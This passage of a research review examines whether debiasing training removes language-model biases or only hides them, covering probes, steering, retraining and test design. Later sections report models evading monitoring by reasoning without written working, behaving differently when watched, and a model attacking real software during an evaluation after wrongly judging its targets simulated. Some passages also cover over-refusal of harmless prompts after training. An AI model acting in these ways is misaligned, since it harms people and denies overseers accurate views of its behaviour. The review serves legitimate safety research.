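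The training data determine which of these lessons a model learns. Chua and colleagues made their cues random because they wanted the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue, not opposed to it. Irpan and colleagues describe training prompts in which the user always prefers a wrong answer. A model could do well on such data by avoiding whatever the user suggests, and it would also do well on their test, where the suggestions were always wrong too.

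Gupta and colleagues tested correct cues as well as wrong ones. After each of the four kinds of consistency training, correct cues had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The models had learned to discount the cue but not to tell when it was right. That is reasonable if the cue contains no evidence, as with a bare "I believe the answer is B" from a stranger, but it would be a fault in an assistant to a doctor, whose hunches are often right.

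Other results suggest the same problem. On tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes exactly, the accuracy of Chua and colleagues' trained model fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. When Irpan and colleagues used consistency training to make Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse disguised harmful requests, it also began to refuse harmless ones that looked similar. The share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1% on one set of 105 prompts. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way might ignore too much information.

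Jhang's anchoring test could detect overcorrection. Besides the random numbers described in the previous section, it includes the same numbers attributed to a reliable reference source. The pull of the numbers is

A = [ln(estimate after high) − ln(estimate after low)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

If the numbers are 600 and 1,350, and the model's estimates are 800 and 1,000, then A = ln(1.25)/ln(2.25), or about 0.28. The difference in A between the reliable source and the random generator measures how well the model distinguishes them. Successful debiasing should bring A close to 0 for random numbers and leave it clearly positive for the reliable source. If both fall to 0, the model now ignores the reliable source too. A negative A means that the model's estimates move away from the numbers.

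The test would also suit fine-tuned models, as long as they can't already answer the questions. As Jhang notes, a model that knows the answer has good reason to ignore both sources.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for reducing social stereotypes that includes a safeguard against reversing them. The researchers train a model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and matching sentences that contradict the stereotype more likely. A penalty keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to those of the original model. They measure how often the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50% is neutral. If the figure for one type of bias drops below 50% during training, they swap the two sets of sentences for that type, which pushes the figure back up.

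With this method, Llama 3 8B's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 67.7% to 51.7%, while its language ability score dropped by only 0.4 points. A rival method that edits the weights directly reduced the preference to 45.2%, a slight reversal, but lowered the language ability score by 26 points. The new method also worked on a second benchmark with different sentences. A figure near 50% is only an average, so a model could reach it by favouring the stereotype in half of the cases and its opposite in the other half. For anchoring, the same safeguard could reverse the direction of training whenever the bias score fell below zero.

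To keep a model from ignoring useful information, the training data must be different and include cues that should matter. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) takes a step towards this with about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic detail, each labelled by whether the detail affects what a correct response must contain. A person's sex may matter to a medical question, for instance, but not to a request for spreadsheet help. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, equalises the average reward within pairs where the detail should make no difference. This made the models more consistent on multiple-choice tests and preserved the quality of their responses. A similar dataset for anchoring would mix random numbers with informative ones, and training would reward the model for ignoring only the random ones.

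## Testing whether training removed a bias or hid it

When a bias score falls after training, the latent bias may be gone, or the model may have learned to give unbiased answers to one kind of question while the latent bias still affects others. In the second case, the training has hidden the bias. This doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone, because fine-tuning can change how a model answers one type of question without changing how it answers others.

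Both explanations predict a low score on the format used in training, so researchers have to look elsewhere.

### Where the predictions differ

The bias score should stay low in all four tests below if training removed the bias, and rise in at least one if training hid it. A high score can also have other causes, so each test needs a control to rule them out.

| Test | What would suggest hiding | Another possible cause |
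|---|---|---|
| Ask in a new format | The bias is as strong as before training | The new format triggers a different bias |
| Use a task that tests for the bias indirectly | The bias affects a summary or a story but not a direct choice | The two tasks have different scales |
| Fine-tune the model on unrelated data | The bias comes back | The new data created a bias of their own |
| Make the prompt look like ordinary use | The bias is stronger than in an obvious test | The added context changed the answers |

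If a model clearly shows the bias in even one test after training, that is strong evidence that training didn't remove it completely. Passing every test doesn't prove the bias is gone, since it might still appear in a format nobody tried.

In an invented example, researchers train a model against anchoring with questions about budget percentages, and its bias score on such questions falls from 0.30 to 0.05. On questions about prices in dollars, a format absent from the training, the score stays at 0.22. Anyone who tested only percentages would report that the bias had fallen by 83%. Averaging the two formats would give a fall from 0.26 to 0.135, which does not describe the change in either format.

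The earlier score on the new format is essential. Without it, 0.22 could be a fall from 0.40 or a rise from 0.10. With it, the researchers can calculate how much of the improvement is specific to the trained format:

(0.30 − 0.05) − (0.22 − 0.22) = 0.25

In this case, all of the improvement is specific to percentages. The researchers would still need a control model given the same amount of further training without anchors, like the one Chua and colleagues used.

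The researchers would also need several training runs. In the cross-tuning experiments by Itzhak and colleagues, bias scores varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.1. If scores vary as much here and the researchers average three runs, each average has a standard error of 0.1/√3, or about 0.06. The gap between the two formats after training is 0.17, and its standard error is about 0.08 if the two scores vary independently. The gap is therefore about twice its standard error, which is only just enough to count as evidence.

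### What transfer to new formats proves

The best result on transfer so far comes from consistency training, which reduced the average effect of eight cues absent from the training data. This rules out the narrowest kind of hiding, in which a model learns to recognise particular training questions. But a model could still learn to discount anything that looks like a hint, and this habit would carry over to new cues while leaving the original bias in place.

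Two findings by Gupta and colleagues fit the broader kind. Their trained models discounted correct cues about as much as wrong ones, and most resisted the cue much less when it came after the answer options instead of before them. The cue's position should not affect a model that no longer has any tendency to follow it. But the tests used small models and cues such as a user's opinion, so they show what a hidden bias could look like rather than how common it is.

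A failure to transfer is ambiguous too, because the new format may test a different bias. Chua and colleagues' training didn't target the preference for the first of two options, and left it almost unchanged. That result doesn't show whether the training removed or hid the effect of a user's suggestion. A failure to transfer is evidence of hiding only if the new format tests the same bias, and researchers need a better reason to think it does than a shared name. For anchoring, they could change the subject, the unit and the scale one at a time. If the bias returned only when the scale changed, the training probably taught the model something about the scale.

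### Stereotypes on direct and indirect tasks

Indirect tasks have a longer history in research on stereotypes, which developers have been trying to train out of chatbots for years. Those results apply to cognitive biases only by analogy. A model may refuse to compare two ethnic groups, but there is no reason for it to refuse to estimate a budget.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok-4.1, on about 45,000 prompts. The prompts covered nine kinds of social bias, including gender, race, caste and accent, in seven tasks. The direct tasks ask the model to choose between groups, such as whether a Brahmin (high caste) or a Chamar (low caste) should lead a temple committee. The indirect tasks include completing a sentence about a member of a group and choosing which group fits a blank. The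 stereotype score is the share of answered prompts on which the model gave the stereotyped answer.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models counter stereotypes when the task is direct and reproduce them when it is indirect, but their main comparison suggests the opposite.

| | Direct decisions: refused | Direct decisions: stereotyped when answered | Sentence completion: refused | Sentence completion: stereotyped when answered |
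|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven models | 16.1% | 98.0% | 9.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 100% | 1.6% | 57.4% |

The models refused more often on the direct decision task than on the completion task, as the hiding hypothesis predicts, but the answers they did give were more stereotyped. This holds even if refusals are counted as unbiased. GPT-5.4-mini gave a stereotyped answer to about 77% of all decision prompts (77.1% answered × 100% of answers stereotyped) and 56% of all completion prompts (98.4% × 57.4%). These rates can't be compared directly, however, because any answer to a choice between two groups either follows the stereotype or goes against it, whereas a free completion may contain no stereotype.

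Results from another direct task, judging which of two sentences is more plausible, fit their conclusion better. The average score was 53.7%, close to the neutral 50%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 15.6%. However, the first sentence always named the marginalised group, so a preference for the first or second sentence, whatever its content, could have distorted these scores.

The study's strongest evidence of hiding is that models refused fill-in-the-blank prompts more often when the description was negative. When the subject was race, they refused 13.6% of prompts with a negative description but only 3.4% of those with a positive one. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. When the models answered, they nearly always chose the stereotyped group for both kinds of description. So they sometimes refused to link a low caste with pollution but readily linked a high caste with purity, which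 implies the same ranking. We would expect this pattern if training had added refusals but left the association intact. However, Kumar and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results don't show what the associations were like before training.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did measure associations before and after. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods of preference training and Mistral 7B with one of them, direct preference optimisation, mostly on data meant to make models helpful and harmless. Their indirect test never mentions race. It presents a tweet in African American English or a version with the same meaning in Standard American English, followed by "He is", and records how probable the model finds words such as "lazy" or "brilliant" as the next word. For each trait, the association score is the average over many tweets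 of

ln [p(trait after African American English) / p(trait after Standard American English)]

A positive score links the trait with African American English. The direct test uses the same formula but names the racial group.

After direct preference optimisation, Llama 3's scores fell by an average of 0.365 on the direct test and rose by 0.175 on the indirect test with matched meanings. These changes multiply the ratio of probabilities by about 0.69 and 1.19, respectively. Mistral's scores fell by 0.116 on the direct test and rose by 0.044 on the indirect test. In both models, the direct associations moved at least twice as far as the indirect ones.

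The average change across all traits doesn't show whether the model's associations improved, because it combines favourable and unfavourable traits. Barnhart and colleagues therefore plotted each trait's association score against how favourable people consider the trait. Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. The same pattern remained after each of the three training methods. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had fine-tuned much more extensively, had scores that varied least with favourability, but it linked nearly all the traits with Standard American English. In a similar test on occupations, which used tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs with African American English.

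The training seems to have failed to address the bias rather than hidden it. The direct associations moved further than the indirect ones but remained unfavourable to African Americans, so the bias was still visible. The training data didn't cover dialect, and Barnhart and colleagues accept that training on such data wouldn't necessarily fix the problem. They also trained only a small set of added weights. General harmlessness training evidently left the indirect associations mostly in place, but training aimed at those associations might reduce them.

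Researchers could test for a hidden cognitive bias by comparing a model's decisions with something else it writes about the same case. They could first train the model to reach the same verdict on an applicant whether it is asked "Should we admit them?" or "Should we reject them?" They could then use either wording of the question when asking the model to summarise the applicant for a colleague, and have people who didn't know the wording rate how favourable each summary was. If the verdicts matched but the ratings differed between wordings, training would have removed the framing effect from the verdicts but not from the summaries.

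### Can a probe find the bias itself?

Behavioural tests can only sample a model's answers. A latent bias should also show up in the model's activations, where a probe might detect it even when the answers look unbiased. CogBias is the most detailed attempt to find cognitive biases this way. In it, Huang and colleagues first measured biases in the answers of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, then looked for them in the activations of the two open-weight models.

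They sort biases into four families. For judgement biases, they use Malberg and colleagues' tests of 30 biases. Across the three models, the suspected feature changed the answer by more than one step on the 11-option scale in 19.8% of cases. The average answer moved by only 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points, but larger shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. For information-processing biases, they test whether a choice between two texts depends on their order, and for response biases, whether the models prefer the first option in opinion questions. Both effects were strong, as described earlier. For social biases, they use questions about stereotypes that the text doesn't give enough information to answer. The models correctly answered that there wasn't enough information 83% to 91% of the time.

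Huang and colleagues first trained probes to distinguish prompts that contained a bias trigger from prompts that also contained an instruction to think carefully and use only objective facts. The probes were over 99% accurate, even in the network's first layer, where little processing of meaning has taken place. The researchers realised that the probes were detecting the instruction.

In the second set, both kinds of prompt had the same scenario, the same question and an instruction of the same length. Only the instruction's advice differed. For judgement biases, one version described past examples as reliable indicators of future performance and mental shortcuts as generally efficient. The other described past examples as unreliable indicators and shortcuts as liable to cause errors. The probes still averaged 97.8% accuracy, which Huang and colleagues take as evidence that the models represent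 the biases internally.

But the probes may still have been detecting the instructions rather than bias. One version of each prompt told the model to trust a shortcut, and the other told it not to. The labels recorded which instruction the prompt contained, not whether the answer was biased, so a probe could predict them correctly even when the model ignored the instruction.

The probes' high accuracy in early layers supports this explanation, because Huang and colleagues themselves treat it as a sign that a probe is detecting wording. For judgement biases, the improved probes had a mean accuracy of 99.82% in both models. If this is the mean over all 80 layers, as it appears to be, the errors in all layers add up to 80 × 0.18 = 14.4 percentage points, so even the probe on the first layer must have told the two instructions apart with at least 85% accuracy. For social biases in Llama, accuracy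 peaked in layer 2.

The other detail comes from the response family. Llama strongly favoured the first option, and its probes separated the prompts with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. Huang and colleagues then applied a probe to each word as Llama wrote its answer. Its ability to tell the two conditions apart dropped to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A signal that disappears when the model starts to answer is a poor candidate for the cause of the answer. (In Qwen the figure was 0.86, and for the other three families it ranged from 0.78 to 1.00.)

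A better probe would keep the wording constant and predict behaviour. Gupta and colleagues came closer to this by training probes to distinguish prompts on which a model had followed a misleading cue from those on which it had resisted. To test whether debiasing had only hidden a bias, researchers could train such probes on a model before and after debiasing. If the debiased model no longer followed the cue, but a probe could still identify the prompts on which the original model had followed it, some trace of the bias would have survived. Even then, the model might represent the cue without using it.

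### Steering the model away from a bias

Steering can show whether a model uses what a probe detects, because it changes the activations and records what happens to the answers. Huang and colleagues calculated the average activations under the "trust" instruction and subtracted the average under the "distrust" instruction. The difference is a direction, v, which they scaled to length 1. While the model was answering, they replaced its activations h in one layer with

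h − αv

where α sets the strength of the push. The bias score in this experiment is the share of answers that count as biased. At the settings that Huang and colleagues selected for the trade-off between bias and ability, steering reduced the score by 26% to 32%.

The next table shows the probes' accuracy, the average reduction in bias, and the change in average accuracy on 25 tests of general ability for each of the two models.

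| Family | Probe accuracy | Reduction in bias | Llama's ability (points) | Qwen's ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 99.8% | 27.9% | +0.1 | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 98.2% | 28.4% | +0.3 | −10.8 |
| Social | 93.9% | 29.7% | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Response | 99.2% | 26.0% | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The ability columns aren't comparable with the bias column, because Huang and colleagues tested ability with weaker steering. For Llama, α was between 1.6 and 3.0 in the bias results but only 0.1 in the ability tests, which is 16 to 30 times weaker. Llama kept its ability at that strength, but steering reduced bias by just 5% to 9%.

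Qwen's losses are more informative because its settings were closer together for the first two families. Steering against judgement biases lowered its score on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, by 50.5 points. Some of the 25 tests had starting scores near zero, probably because of formatting problems. Those scores could hardly fall, so the averages may understate the damage.

Stronger steering eliminated the measured bias. But in a preliminary test, much weaker steering had already reduced accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, to zero. A model in that state isn't unbiased in any useful sense. In the social test, an answer counts as biased if it makes a definite judgement, so a garbled answer would count as unbiased.

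The most important control replaced v with 100 random directions of the same length. With α at 1.5, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.116 to 0.130, and the random ones by 0.087 to 0.145. None of the eight comparisons (four families in two models) showed a significant difference, and the random directions did better in three of them. A direction learned from one family also worked about as well on the other families as on its own, with average reductions of 0.13 and 0.14.

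Huang and colleagues acknowledge that any large enough disturbance reduces the bias score, but argue that the learned directions capture something meaningful because they did slightly better on average. This is weak evidence. Their experiment doesn't identify a part of the model that stores the bias, so researchers can't use these directions to check whether training removed it.

A version of the experiment could still help detect a hidden bias. Researchers would add a direction to a debiased model instead of subtracting it from a biased one. If this brought the bias back and random directions of the same length did not, the model would still have the means to produce it. Researchers would also need to confirm that the model could still answer ordinary questions, and that adding the same direction didn't create the bias in a model that had never shown it.

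### Does the bias return after retraining?

Developers often fine-tune a model several times, and companies that use it may fine-tune it again. If a bias returned after training on, say, customer-service conversations, that would be a practical problem whatever the cause. It would also suggest that the earlier training had hidden the bias rather than removed it, unless the new data had created the bias again.

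The idea comes from experience with other trained behaviours, especially refusals. A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse them less often after fine-tuning, even on harmless examples. The simplest explanation is that the earlier training suppressed the ability to comply without deleting it.

For a cognitive bias, the test would have three steps:

1. Debias a model and confirm that its score is low.
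2. Fine-tune it on data that have nothing to do with the bias, and measure the score again.
3. Do the same to the original model and to a model that never showed the bias.

The third step is needed because ordinary instruction data can raise a model's bias scores, as Itzhak and colleagues' first study showed. Suppose the debiased model's score rises from 0.05 to 0.20 after training on such data. If a model that never had the bias rises from 0.00 to 0.15 on the same data, the new data probably caused both increases. If that model stays at 0.00, the debiased model has probably recovered its old bias. If results vary between seeds as much as they did in the cross-tuning experiments, one run of each model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

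A more sensitive version of the test measures how quickly the bias comes back. Researchers would train the debiased model and the model that never had the bias on a few biased answers at a time. If the debiased model needed 10 examples to reach a bias score of 0.20 and the other needed 200, some of the bias must have remained. The two models should otherwise be as similar as possible, because some models learn faster than others whatever they are trained on.

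None of the debiased models in the previous section had unrelated training afterwards, so those results leave this question open. Barnhart and colleagues provide one hint that the order of training matters. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 on 100,000 general instructions before the preference training, the preference training changed its indirect associations by 0.053 instead of 0.175. Unrelated training can evidently make associations harder to shift, but this result doesn't show whether it can also undo a shift that has already happened.

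### Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention

Reading a reasoning model's written reasoning seems to be an easier check, and it can reveal a bias. If a model writes that a user's suggestion points to B and then chooses B, the suggestion clearly influenced it. But reasoning that doesn't mention the suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion had no effect.

Matched prompts can be used to estimate how often a suggestion changes a model's answer without being mentioned in the response. Suppose a model chooses B in 30 of 100 responses when the user suggests B, and in 10 of 100 when the user suggests nothing. If the suggestion never changes an answer from B to something else, it accounts for about 20 of the 30 B answers. If only five responses mention the suggestion, at least 15 of those 20 answers changed without mentioning it.

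Consistency training could make a model more likely to hide a bias, because the reasoning it learns to copy never mentions the cue. The model therefore practises both resisting the cue and leaving it out of its reasoning. If it gets better at leaving the cue out than at resisting it, it will sometimes still follow the cue without mentioning it. Imran and colleagues found this in both of their models. For this reason, their own method, rate matching, doesn't train on the text of the reasoning.

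A model's written reasoning may not show the bias behind an answer. In *Self-Debias*, a study of social bias, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about stereotypes, and it got 89 wrong. In 29.2% of those errors, the reasoning contained a step that relied on a stereotype. The other 70.8% could be ordinary mistakes or cases where a stereotype influenced the answer without appearing in the reasoning, and we can't distinguish the two from the reasoning alone.

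Feng and colleagues also forced models to start from a biased thought, for example that chief executives need to be dominant and so the male candidate fits better. Models objected with a word such as "wait" or "but" in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, and even then they usually reached a biased conclusion. The same method could test a debiased model. If training had only taught the model to leave out the biased thought, it might still reason from that thought when a tester supplied it. A fair test would include a control with an unrelated false premise, because any model may go wrong when it starts from one.

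Reading a model's working is also becoming less reliable in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An anchor could shift an estimate with far less computation than these problems require, so there is no reason to expect its influence to appear in the working.

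### When the model suspects a test

A model may answer more carefully when a prompt looks like a test. If so, a model trained to remove a bias could pass every laboratory test and still show the bias in use. AISI also found, in the same summary, that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

The clearest recent example concerns security rather than bias. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were only simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

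Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. This is the same dispute as whether training removed a bias or hid it, and it remains unresolved even though two well-equipped organisations have studied the behaviour closely.

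Järviniemi and colleagues' results also suggest caution about relying on a model's predictions of its own behaviour. A model that correctly explains why a random number should not affect a prison sentence may still give longer sentences after seeing high numbers. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model identified it as a possible test. A high bias score is therefore evidence of bias whether or not the model's reasoning mentions a test, but such a mention makes a low score weaker evidence that the bias is absent.

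Telling a model that an anchor is random makes it clear that the number should not affect the answer. It also makes the test easier to recognise, because people asking for real advice rarely mention a random number. Researchers could avoid this by taking real requests that contain an irrelevant number, such as an invoice reference, and replacing it with a random one without telling the model.

They could then compare these disguised prompts with obvious tests of the same bias, before and after training. Suppose the model scores 0.30 on both before training, and afterwards scores 0.05 on the obvious test and 0.25 on the disguised one. That would suggest that training had mainly taught the model to avoid the bias in obvious tests. The scores from before training are needed here too, because extra context can change a bias score on its own, as neutral messages did in Weerasekara and colleagues'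 experiments.

### Was there ever one bias to remove?

The evidence that training removed a bias, rather than hid it, is strongest where the effect extends beyond the trained cue. There is also an argument that activation consistency training removes bias, because it acts on the model's internal processing. If the activations with and without a cue matched exactly, a hidden bias would have almost no way to affect the answer except through attention to the cue's words. But the method barely raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's resistance to wrong suggestions.

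The way trained models fail fits better with training having hidden a bias than with its having removed it. They refuse a negative stereotype but accept the matching positive one, follow a cue without mentioning it, and follow a cue they had resisted once it is moved. Base models can also score low on a bias yet be easily led to show it. Mistral's base version showed the certainty effect after being given a few unrelated questions and answers. But most of this evidence concerns stereotypes or misleading hints, and no one has shown that a model successfully debiased for anchoring, framing or loss aversion still has the bias.

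A bias score may be the sum of many small habits, each tied to certain words, layouts or subjects, rather than a measure of the single disposition that both views assume. Huang's study of moral dilemmas split one apparent bias into a pull towards the word "no" and a pull towards the last option. In CogBias, adding an instruction to be objective raised the share of answers that matched the control from 17.7% to 24.3% in the framing tests, but lowered it from 42.8% to 21.8% in the tests of hyperbolic discounting, the preference for immediate rewards. Barnhart and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3.2 that can process images linked extreme traits with African American English when given only text, but with white people when given photographs of people. It is hard to say which of these opposite results would be the model's real bias.

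Steering did no better than random directions, which also fits this view, although Huang and colleagues may have been looking for the wrong direction. If there are many habits, the invented model stayed at 0.22 on prices because training had changed only its habit with percentages, not because training had hidden the bias.

Researchers could test whether one latent bias or several separate habits cause anchoring on percentages, prices and prison sentences by debiasing a model many times with different seeds and measuring all three each time. If one bias causes all three, runs that leave more of it in place should show more anchoring on every measure, and unrelated fine-tuning should bring all three back together. If the habits are separate, the scores should vary independently. Debiasing would then have to cover each format in which the model will be used, because success in one would not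 predict success in the others.
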